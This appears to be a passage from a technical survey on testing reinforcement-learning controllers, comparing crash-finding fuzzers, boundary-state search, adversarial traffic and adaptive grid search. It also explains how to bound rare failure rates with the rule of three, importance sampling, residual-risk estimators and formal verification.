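On BipedalWalker, random testing found 83 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, and MDPFuzz found 123 times as many. Per test, they found only 1.4 and 2.5 times as many, respectively. Most of the gap therefore comes from SeqDivFuzz running fewer tests, and it ran out of seeds within eight hours. QDFuzz found the most crashes per test, but MDPFuzz and random testing both found more in total.

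The figure that matters depends on the simulator. Random testing ran about ten BipedalWalker tests a second, so even a short calculation after each test slowed testing substantially. In CARLA, a test took about 18 seconds, and all six methods ran similar numbers of tests. SeqDivFuzz still found only half as many crashes as random testing, so its slow calculations don't fully explain its poor results.

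On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started every run with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes, which looks like an upper limit. Kang and colleagues say that CureFuzz removes seeds aggressively, so it may drop each seed after its first crash. If so, the total reflects the number of initial seeds more than CureFuzz's ability to find crashes.

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute its lead to fast, lightweight guidance, and they cite the replication as their reason for using an updated version of MDPFuzz. They didn't run MDPFuzz both with and without its density model, so the results don't show whether the density model helped.

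The CARLA results also varied a lot. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, and QDFuzz averaged 195 with a standard deviation of about 133. QDFuzz's lead of 38 crashes over random testing is small compared with that variation. Kang and colleagues conclude that guided exploration becomes critical in complex tasks, but five runs that vary this much are weak evidence for that, especially as CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did worse than random testing.

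### Different crashes or the same crash again

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the initial state or the path differs, so two cars that hit the same lorry from starting points a centimetre apart count as two unique crashes. To measure variety, they group similar crashes into clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters of initial conditions, and output diversity is the number of clusters of paths.

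| Method | BipedalWalker: input | BipedalWalker: output | CARLA: input | CARLA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On Mountain Car, every method had an output diversity of 2.0, and input diversity ranged only from 2.0 to 2.8. The many 2.0s probably mean that the clustering found no clear groups, because the score used to choose the number of clusters requires at least two.

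On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had an input diversity of 8 but an output diversity of only 2.0, tied for the lowest. Its crashes started from varied terrain, but the robot moved in much the same way each time. The paper's discussion mistakenly reports the 8 as output diversity and calls it the highest.

The paper recommends SeqDivFuzz for finding diverse crashes, but its statistical tests give little support for this. Input diversity did not differ significantly between any of the six methods. For output diversity, random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz were in the better group, and SeqDivFuzz was in the worse one. Random testing, which is not designed to seek diversity, thus did as well as any method on both measures.

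Retraining provides a better argument for SeqDivFuzz. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker controller on crashes from each method in turn, using the same number of recorded steps each time, and then ran all six methods again. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes in this experiment, but when the controller was retrained on its crashes, every method found 2% to 80% fewer crashes than before. When the controller was retrained on crashes from QDFuzz, which had found 2,418, random testing found 15% more crashes and MDPFuzz 31% more. A small set of crashes can therefore be more useful for repair than a large one. The controller retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes still failed 1.6% of a separate set of 1,000 random tests.

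### Starting next to the danger

A fuzzer may need many small changes to reach a dangerous state. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for dangerous states first and starts the controller there. The method was tested on controllers that play the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the character must reach the end of a level without dying.

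Tappler and colleagues' program searches for a way through a game level without using the controller. It tries one action after another, and when the character dies, it goes back a step and tries something else. They call the states along the successful route where the program had to go back *boundary states*. In these states, the character can still survive, but one wrong action may make death certain.

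To run a test, the program replays the successful route up to a boundary state and hands over to the controller for 40 steps. The test fails if the character dies in that time. Tappler and colleagues build three kinds of suite from the boundary states:

- The simple suite has one test per boundary state.
- The interval suite also hands over up to $i$ steps earlier or later, which gives $2i + 1$ tests per boundary state.
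- The action-coverage suite goes back $k$ steps and tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions before handing over.

With $|A|$ available actions, the third suite has $|A|^k$ tests per boundary state. The table shows how the number of test runs grows with $k$ for a controller with five actions and a route with 12 boundary states, if the tester runs every test ten times, as Tappler and colleagues did.

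| Steps $k$ | Tests per boundary state | Tests in the suite | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 600 |
| 2 | 25 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 37,500 | 375,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 117,187,500 | 1,171,875,000 |

Covering all action sequences is practical only for very short sequences, and for a car that chooses an action ten times a second, even ten steps are only one second of driving. Even with $k = 2$, one suite for the game's second level didn't finish in time for publication. Some of the sequences kill the character before the controller takes over, so they don't test the controller.

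The simple suite was already effective. The controller with the most actions failed about 38% of its runs, and the one with only two actions, running and jumping to the right, failed about 10%. The interval suite also found failures at two boundary states where the simple suite had found none. Searching for the route took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the controllers took several days on a cluster.

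In the car-following example, this approach could find the crash that transition coverage missed. Suppose the brakes can decelerate the car at up to eight metres per second squared, but the controller never uses more than five. With a gap of six metres, the car can avoid a collision at closing speeds up to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 6 \cdot 8}$, or about 9.8 metres per second, but this controller crashes above 7.7. A test that starts just below 9.8 exposes the weakness immediately, because its starting speed is based on what the car could do rather than on which cells earlier tests have visited.

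The drawback is that the controller might never get into that situation, because the program found its route without the controller, which may take a different path through the level. Tappler and colleagues answer that a safe controller should stay safe in any situation it faces. That is a reasonable standard, but a failure rate of 38% at boundary states doesn't mean the controller dies in 38% of normal games. The method also needs a route through the task that a search can find, and finding one is easier in a game that runs from left to right than in city traffic.

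### Training an opponent

The methods so far mostly choose where an episode starts. MORLOT, a tool Ul Haq and colleagues built for testing driving systems, changes the surroundings while the car drives. At each step, it takes one of 17 actions, such as making the vehicle ahead steer slightly left or increasing the fog. It uses reinforcement learning to find which actions cause trouble, while the driving system under test stays fixed.

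MORLOT keeps a separate table of action values for each of its six requirements. For most of them, the reward grows as the car gets closer to a violation. A requirement is covered once it has been violated. At every step, MORLOT picks the uncovered requirement whose last reward was highest and usually takes the best action from that requirement's table.

Ul Haq and colleagues found that MORLOT covered more requirements than random testing. In the replication by Giamattei and colleagues, this advantage disappeared once random testing could also use the simulator's collision sensors. In four-hour runs, MORLOT caused an average of 6.15 violations on the straight road, compared with 6.20 for random testing. The averages were 16.35 and 15.35 on the left turn, and 5.45 and 5.30 on the right turn. Coverage didn't differ significantly on any road.

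Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. The first is that it doesn't abstract its states. Its tables have one row per state, defined by 19 exact values such as positions and speeds. Two states almost never match exactly, so MORLOT kept adding rows and rarely returned to one it had learned about. Very fine cells cause the same problem for coverage.

The second is the choice of target. Once MORLOT had covered the easy requirements, it usually targeted collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs. The car often drove close to signs, so the reward was high, but it never hit one. MORLOT therefore spent the rest of its time on a requirement it couldn't violate, while others remained uncovered.

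Giamattei and colleagues then trained an opponent with DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table and so can generalize between similar states. Its only goal was to make the car hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but did significantly worse on the left turn. There, it learned to keep the vehicle in front close to the car, which earned a reward at every step but rarely led to a collision.

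In most collisions, the vehicle in front hit an obstacle and stopped with its rear end still in the lane, and the car behind failed to avoid it. A trained opponent can therefore produce many failures that all reveal the same weakness. This is useful for confirming that weakness, but less useful for finding others.

### Searching for the edge of success

When the test conditions form a grid, the tester can use earlier results to decide which grid points to try next. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) did this for a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. Their controller, G-Maneuver, produces a schedule of five phases, with conditions for switching from one to the next, rather than choosing an action at every step.

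They varied six parameters in CARLA:

- the weather (4 levels)
- the wait before the manoeuvre (4 levels)
- the reverse speed at which steering begins (4 levels)
- the change of heading at which counter-steering begins (3 levels)
- the time of day (2 levels)
- the time the simulation continues afterwards (3 levels)

This gives $4 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 1{,}152$ combinations. A trial passed if the car turned to within ten degrees of 180 and had almost stopped rotating and sliding at the end. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran the whole grid once, and 195 trials (16.9%) passed. G-Maneuver's developers had reported 90.11% under the conditions they used to develop it.

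The comparison is harsher than it looks because it varies the two switching thresholds, which are part of the controller. It therefore tests versions of the schedule that the developers hadn't chosen, and six of the twelve threshold combinations never passed. No trial with the shortest wait passed either, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. The controller clearly works only in a narrow range of conditions, but 16.9% isn't an estimate of how often it would succeed on a road.

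Chandra Shekar and colleagues then replayed an adaptive search on the recorded results to see how much of the grid it would have needed. The search has four stages:

1. Try all combinations of the lowest and highest levels, in each kind of weather (128 trials).
2. Wherever one trial passes and another on the same line fails, try the point halfway between them, and repeat until the two results are next to each other (60 trials).
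3. Try points in the middle of the grid (32 trials).
4. Try every neighbour of each trial that passed (411 trials).

The second and fourth stages repeat until they add nothing new. In total, the search used 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid.

By one measure, its coverage was perfect, since it had tried every level of every parameter. But four trials are enough for that:

| Trial | Weather | Wait | Reverse speed | Heading | Time of day | Time afterwards |
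|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0.5 s | 6 m/s | 75° | day | 0 s |
| 2 | cloudy | 2.5 s | 10 m/s | 90° | night | 5 s |
| 3 | fog | 4.5 s | 14 m/s | 105° | day | 10 s |
| 4 | rain | 6.5 s | 18 m/s | 75° | night | 0 s |

The suite needs at least four trials because three of the parameters have four levels each, but these four trials show almost nothing about where the controller works.

The second measure is more informative. Chandra Shekar and colleagues count how many points the search found on the pass-fail boundary, which they define as all passing points with at least one failing neighbour. Every passing point on this grid had a failing neighbour, so the boundary consists of all 195 passing trials. The search found 181 of them (92.8%), while a random choice of 631 trials would have found about 107 on average.

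The 14 missing trials were all in two small regions where the car succeeded, at reverse speeds of 14 and 18 metres per second with a heading threshold of 75 degrees. At 14 metres per second, 12 of 96 trials passed, but the search tried 36 of the 96 and found none of the 12. A random choice of 36 would have had only about a 0.2% chance of missing them all. A likely cause is the search's bias toward extreme values, since half of the first-stage trials used the shortest wait, and the car always failed with that wait.

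At 18 metres per second, only two of 96 trials passed. Time of day and the time afterwards had almost no effect on the results, so the 96 trials amount to 16 combinations of weather and wait, each with six near-repeats. No combination passed more than two of its six trials, which suggests that the car occasionally succeeds by chance at this speed rather than that there is a small safe region.

The same observation suggests a way to test the controller in fewer trials. Chandra Shekar and colleagues included those two parameters only to check their setup and didn't expect them to affect the manoeuvre. Fixing these irrelevant parameters leaves $4 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 = 192$ combinations. Running each once would take less than a third of the 631 trials, a larger saving than the adaptive search achieved, and would include every combination in the two regions that the search missed.

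The search is also better at finding passing trials than failing ones. It found 450 of the 957 failing trials, whereas a random sample of the same size would have found about 524. That suits the study, which aimed to find safe settings for trials with a real car. A tester looking for rare failures would have to reverse the fourth stage and explore around failing trials instead of passing ones. Otherwise, with a controller that passes 99% of trials, trying every neighbour of each pass would soon mean running almost the whole grid. The reversed search could follow a region of failure once it had found one, but it could miss small, isolated failures, just as this search missed small, isolated successes.

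## How many tests a rare failure needs

Once a test reaches a region of failure, a search can explore the states around it. Reaching that region for the first time depends partly on luck, and can take thousands of tests if the failure is rare.

As with repeated runs of a random test, if each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests fails is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

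In the car-following example, suppose 0.2% of the entries into cell F that occur in ordinary driving end in a collision. T1 never enters F, and T2 enters it once. If T2's entry is a random draw from the ordinary ones, the suite has full transition coverage and a 0.2% chance of finding the failure. A 95% chance requires $0.998^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1{,}496.4$$

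so the tester needs 1,497 separately drawn entries, not 1,497 repetitions of T2.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so a 95% chance of detection takes about $3/p$ tests. A failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many tests. Raising the chance of detection to 99% adds far fewer; when $p = 0.002$, the number of tests rises from 1,497 to 2,301.

### What a clean record rules out

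A tester usually doesn't know $p$. If $n$ tests all pass, the tester can work out which failure rates would have made such a clean record unlikely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the *rule of three*.

| Tests, all passed | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
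| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

T2's single safe passage through F therefore rules out only failure rates above 95%. Even if all 185 tests per cell required by Arab and colleagues' formula passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%. The bound applies only when every test passes; with one failure among $n$ tests, it rises to about $4.7/n$.

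Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. They conclude that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough. That is a minimum, because a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million crash-free miles. If it then retrains the controller, it has to start counting again from zero, because the old version drove those miles.

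### Starting in the dangerous cell

Suppose 1% of ordinary episodes enter F, once each. Then one ordinary episode in 50,000 ends in this collision, and the tester needs about 150,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it. At five minutes each, they would take one machine 17 months. The 1,497 episodes that start in F would take just over five days. Starting in F cuts the testing time by a factor of about 100 because the tester no longer runs the 99% of episodes that never reach F.

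Coverage provides part of this saving. A tester who runs random episodes needs 299 for a 95% chance of entering F at least once, whereas the suite of T1 and T2 is built to enter it. But that one entry is equivalent to only about 100 ordinary episodes, and finding the failure takes 150,000. Once T2 has covered D→F, the other 1,496 entries add nothing to transition coverage.

The saving also depends on where in F the episodes start. In the pool of 1,000 tests that enter F, ten fall into the severe half, F2, and two of those crash. Suppose this matches ordinary driving. A tester who draws gaps and closing speeds evenly might put half the starts in F2, and 10% of the tests would then crash, 50 times the ordinary rate. This makes the failure much easier to find, but the 10% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary driving. A tester who always starts from the same mild state would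 never find the failure.

Restarting the controller from states in which ordinary episodes entered F saves no episodes if the tester has to record every one of those states first. At one entry per 100 episodes, collecting 1,497 different entries takes about 150,000 ordinary episodes. The tester has to estimate the distribution of entry states from less data, for example by fitting a curve to a few hundred recorded entries, or from another source, such as measurements of real traffic. Both estimates can be wrong for the rare states that lead to crashes, because those states have the least data.

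### Adding up the cells

To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the tester can sort episodes into groups, for example by the most dangerous cell each one enters, so that every episode belongs to exactly one group. If group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of ordinary episodes and fails with probability $p_i$, the overall failure rate is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

If F is one group, everything else is the other, and no failures occur outside F, this is $0.01 \times 0.002 = 0.00002$, the same one in 50,000 as before.

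How should the tester divide $n$ tests between the groups? With $n_i$ tests in group $i$, the variance of the estimate is $\sum w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i)/n_i$. For a fixed total, it is smallest when

$$n_i \propto w_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If one in a million episodes outside F fails, the best plan puts 31% of the tests in F, while random testing would put 1% there. The tester needs rough values of $p_i$ in advance to use the formula, and can get them from a first round of tests.

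If every test passes, there are no such values to use. The clean record rules out every combination of failure rates under which it would have had less than a 5% chance. Among the combinations that remain, the worst one puts all the failures into the group with the fewest tests relative to its use, so the bound on the overall rate is about

$$P \le 3 \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}$$

This is smallest when $n_i = n\,w_i$, which means dividing the tests among the cells in the same proportions as ordinary driving. The bound is then $3/n$, the same as the rule of three gives. So if no test fails and there is no outside knowledge to use, sorting the driving into cells does not improve the bound.

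So the factor of 100 applies only to finding the crash in F or bounding the failure rate there, not to the car as a whole. After 1,497 clean starts in F and no other tests, the tester knows nothing about the other 99% of driving. The tester would need separate evidence that those other episodes are safe to claim a bound of one in 50,000 for all driving.

Some failures also do more harm than others. If a failure in group $i$ does harm $c_i$, the tester can bound the expected harm by replacing $w_i$ with $c_i w_i$, and should then allot tests in proportion to $c_i w_i$. The tester can do this before any test has failed. If a collision in F is ten times as harmful as a failure elsewhere, F should get 9% of the tests.

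### Oversampling the dangerous cases

*Importance sampling* lets the tester run dangerous cases more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. The tester draws each start $x$ from a distribution $q$ instead of the ordinary distribution $p_X$, and gives it the weight $W = p_X(x)/q(x)$. With $C_t = 1$ if test $t$ fails and 0 if it passes, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\, C_t$$

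If half of the starts in F are drawn from F2 instead of the ordinary 1%, each test in F2 gets the weight $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and each test in the mild part, F1, gets $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. Out of 1,000 tests, 500 start in F2 and about 100 crash. The estimate is $100 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$, or 0.2%, which is correct. With ordinary starts, 1,000 tests would produce about two crashes, and the tester would need roughly 55 times as many tests for an equally precise estimate.

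The correction works only if $q$ gives some probability to every start from which the controller can fail in ordinary use. Suppose mild entries also crash once in 10,000, because of ice, and the tester takes only 1% of the tests from F1. Each of these tests has a weight of 99, so one such crash in 1,000 total tests would raise an estimate of 0.2% by almost ten percentage points. Usually no such crash occurs, and the estimate looks stable but omits the crashes on ice. If the tester takes no tests from F1, the estimate will omit them however many tests are run.

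### Predicting failures from weaker controllers

In the example, the tester already knows that F2 is dangerous. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network, the *failure predictor* $f(x)$, to estimate the probability that the controller fails when it starts from $x$.

Training the predictor is hard because failures are rare. After about 300,000 training episodes, one of Uesato and colleagues' controllers, which keeps a simulated humanoid standing, fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for a network to learn from. They therefore use data from earlier in training, when the controller failed more often, and give the predictor the stage of training as an input. The predictor doesn't have to get the final controller's failure rate right, as long as it ranks the starts correctly, because multiplying every prediction by the same number affects neither method below.

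To find a failure, the program draws many starts from the ordinary distribution, runs the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until something fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling:

1. Draw a start $x$ from the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep it with probability $f(x)^{\alpha}$, and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the controller from $x$ and divide the outcome (1 or 0) by $f(x)^{\alpha}$.
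4. Average the results and multiply by the mean of $f^{\alpha}$ over many ordinary starts, which needs no simulation.

The best exponent is $\alpha = 1/2$ if the predictor is exact. The part of the variance that depends on $q$ is $\int p_X(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p_X\sqrt{f}$. If two starts are equally common and have failure probabilities of 20% and 5%, the tester should therefore run the first twice as often as the second.

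Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a driving simulator in which any collision with a wall is a failure. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find the first failure, as a median over five controllers, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
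| Driving: first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

With the predictor, finding one failure took about 200 times fewer tests on the driving task and over 3,000 times fewer on the humanoid, but estimating the failure rate took only 14 and 34 times fewer, respectively. The reduction was smaller because an estimate needs samples from every way of failing, while a search can keep returning to one known weakness. Finding the first humanoid failure took an average of 77 hours of computing time with random testing and 76 minutes with the predictor, including 70 minutes to train it.

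The method also helped choose between controllers. Random testing of 50 versions of the humanoid controller had found no failures in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so it couldn't rank those 36. The predictor-based estimates led to a version more than three times as robust.

All this assumes that the final controller fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler method that reran the starts of old training failures found no failures on one of the five humanoid controllers, although that controller still fell from other starts. If retraining gives the car-following controller a weakness that no earlier version had, the predictor may assign a low risk to the starts that expose it, and the estimate will probably be too low.

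Uesato and colleagues treat their accurate estimates as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures. They could check the accuracy because they had also run 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, but a tester who can run that many doesn't need the predictor. Their practical safeguard is to run random testing alongside the predictor and use the random estimate if several failures turn up, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

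### Accelerated driving tests

Choosing a test's starting conditions is often not enough on a road, because the danger comes from what other drivers do later. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies importance sampling to the surrounding traffic. The tested car's controller stays the same, and the other vehicles normally behave as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network.

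The weight of an episode is a product over its time steps:

$$W = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the other vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the traffic situation. $P$ is the probability of that behaviour in recorded traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the test. If the test changed the traffic slightly at every step, the factors would multiply into very different weights. For example, 300 factors of 1.05 give a weight of more than two million, and 300 factors of 0.95 give about 0.0000002. If the test changes only a few steps, the factors for the other steps stay at 1.

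The network has to learn which steps to change, but almost none of the steps matter. Feng and colleagues remove the uncritical steps from the training data and join up the rest. In one experiment, which trained traffic to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining steps, but not when trained on the full data.

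The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate with a 30% margin of error. The last two rows come from tests of a real car driving among virtual vehicles on test tracks.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190,000,000 | 91,000 |
| Roundabout | 8,910,000 | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25,000,000 | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21,000,000 | 117 |

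On the simulated highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary tests and once in 312 tests with the trained traffic. A 30% margin at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes if they all count equally, or about 190 million ordinary tests. The 91,000 tests with trained traffic include almost 300 crashes. These tests need more crashes because the crashes have different weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the result.

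The same traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, again about a thousand times faster than ordinary traffic, which helps a team that retrains its controller often. However, the estimates are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues call them unbiased because on average they match what that model would give. The study varies mainly the road layout and the other vehicles, and the 91,000 tests can't cover hazards such as black ice or a lorry losing its load unless the traffic model includes them.

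### The chance that the next test shows something new

None of these methods helps a tester who has no idea what to look for. The *Good–Turing estimator* gives at least a measure of how much remains undiscovered. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to Good and Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If $f_1$ is the number of items that exactly one of $n$ tests has shown, the chance that the next test shows a new item is about

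$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose each test shows one item. A test removed at random from the $n$ tests has probability $f_1/n$ of showing an item missing from the rest, because $f_1$ of the tests show an item that occurred only once. The next test has nearly the same probability of showing a new item, since it is compared with $n$ tests instead of $n-1$.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing ordinary software. In one example, a fuzzer ran an image library on 63.6 million inputs over 12 hours. By then, 447 execution paths had been taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Böhme also counts a first crash as a discovery, so the chance of a discovery is at least as high as the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so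 far.

For a controller with a few coarse cells, the estimate can be dangerously low. Suppose the controller crashes on 0.2% of entries, but 1,000 different starts in F all pass and together take the same few transitions many times each. Then $f_1$ and the estimated chance of a discovery are both zero. All 1,000 tests pass in 13.5% of campaigns. In another 27%, exactly one test crashes, and the estimate is 0.1% although nothing remains to be discovered. The errors cancel on average, but the estimate is always too low when all the tests pass. In that case the rule of three gives 0.3%, which is above the true rate of 0.2%.

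Böhme's example avoids this problem because the library has thousands of paths with very different frequencies, so the rare paths already found indicate how many remain. Finer cells around F would make the controller's case more like the library's, since unusual entries would show up as cells visited only once.

An episode usually exercises several items, and Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that $f_1/n$ then estimates the expected number of new items, which can exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one item seen only once, and divide by $n$. If T1, T2 and T3 were random draws, $f_1/n$ would be 3/3, or 100%, because only T1 takes transitions 3 and 4, and only T2 takes transition 8. Two of the three tests contain such a transition, so the corrected estimate would be 67%. Three tests are too few for either formula, and both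 estimates are far too high, since the tests have already taken all eight feasible transitions.

On eight real programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one-fifth that of the Good–Turing estimate. A tester who stops once the estimate falls below a set threshold would waste about seven times as much testing time with Good–Turing. The Good–Turing error is at least safe, because it makes the tester test for too long.

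Like the Chao1 formula, the standard estimators of residual risk assume random sampling from a fixed distribution, but coverage guidance keeps changing the distribution. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the tests the fuzzer generates, not to the situations a car meets on the road. Such an estimate can help a tester decide when to stop fuzzing, but estimating the failure rate in ordinary driving requires tests drawn from ordinary driving, or weights that correct for the difference.

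Later work has also used more than pass or fail. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates from the largest differences seen so far between program runs to larger ones. A tester could do the same with the smallest gap in each car-following episode and estimate how often the gap would reach zero. This may work for weak braking, because the remaining gap shrinks smoothly as the closing speed rises. It would miss a failure that happens without near misses, such as a sensor that suddenly stops detecting the vehicle in front.

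Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, ask how few samples are needed to decide whether a policy's expected long-term reward exceeds a threshold. If the only reward is a penalty for a collision, this is close to deciding whether the failure rate is acceptable. They prove a lower limit on the number of samples, and their algorithm approaches it as the required confidence grows. The limit depends on which environment is most easily confused with the real one, among those where the answer would be the opposite. The algorithm needs a finite set of states and a simulator that can start from any state and action, so it would suit an abstract model of the car better than a full driving simulator.

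### Proving a whole cell safe

Sampling can lower the bound on a cell's failure rate but never bring it to zero. A proof can, because it covers every state in the cell. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of question that a proof can answer.

The easier question is whether the network chooses an unsafe action for any input in a given region. For the car, the region could be F2 and the unsafe action any braking weaker than seven metres per second squared. A solver that works on the network's equations would return a counterexample, since this controller never brakes harder than five. It could do so without simulating an episode, while random entries into F need 1,497 tests for a 95% chance of finding one. But the tester has to know in advance how hard the car should brake, which means they have already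 identified the danger.

Checking whether any episode that starts in the cell can end in a collision is harder, and requires equations for the car and the vehicle in front as well as for the network. The verifier computes a set that contains every state the car could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes a collision, the cell is safe for the number of steps computed.

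These sets are usually too large. Suppose the car enters F nine metres behind the vehicle in front, closing at a speed $v$ between 4 and 8 metres per second, and then brakes at a constant $v/2$ metres per second squared. It closes $v^2/(2 \cdot v/2) = v$ metres of the gap, so at least one metre always remains. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity loses the link between speed and braking. It combines the highest speed, 8, with the weakest braking, 2, and calculates that the car might need 16 metres.

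The usual remedy is to split the region and try again. The next table shows the worst distance the verifier computes when it divides the speeds into equal slices.

| Slices | Worst computed distance | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 m | no |
| 2 | 10.7 m | no |
| 4 | 9.1 m | no |
| 8 | 8.5 m | yes |

Eight slices are easy to check, but if all twenty variables of the highway simulator needed eight slices each, there would be about $10^{18}$ boxes. Even the single-step question is NP-hard to decide for common kinds of network, and the excess usually grows with each additional step. Most of the tools in the survey analyse single decisions, which limits their use for controllers because a series of individually acceptable actions can still lead to a crash.

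A proof can therefore replace sampling when the cell has few variables, the controller is small, and the car soon leaves for states already known to be safe. The proof also needs a model of the surroundings that includes everything they might do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes *model checking* as exploring every possible execution of a model. The graph of recorded transitions isn't complete enough for this. Model checking would find no collision in the car-following graph, because no recorded episode contains one. Similarly, a proof for a dry road doesn't cover ice. If the controller's input is camera images, the tester also can't easily describe "near and closing fast" as a set of images.

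A successful proof provides the evidence about the other cells that sampling lacked. If the tester can prove that no episode outside F ends in a collision, the overall collision rate is $w_F\, p_F$, and 1,497 clean starts drawn from ordinary entries into F bound it at about one in 50,000. Random testing would need 150,000 clean episodes for the same bound.
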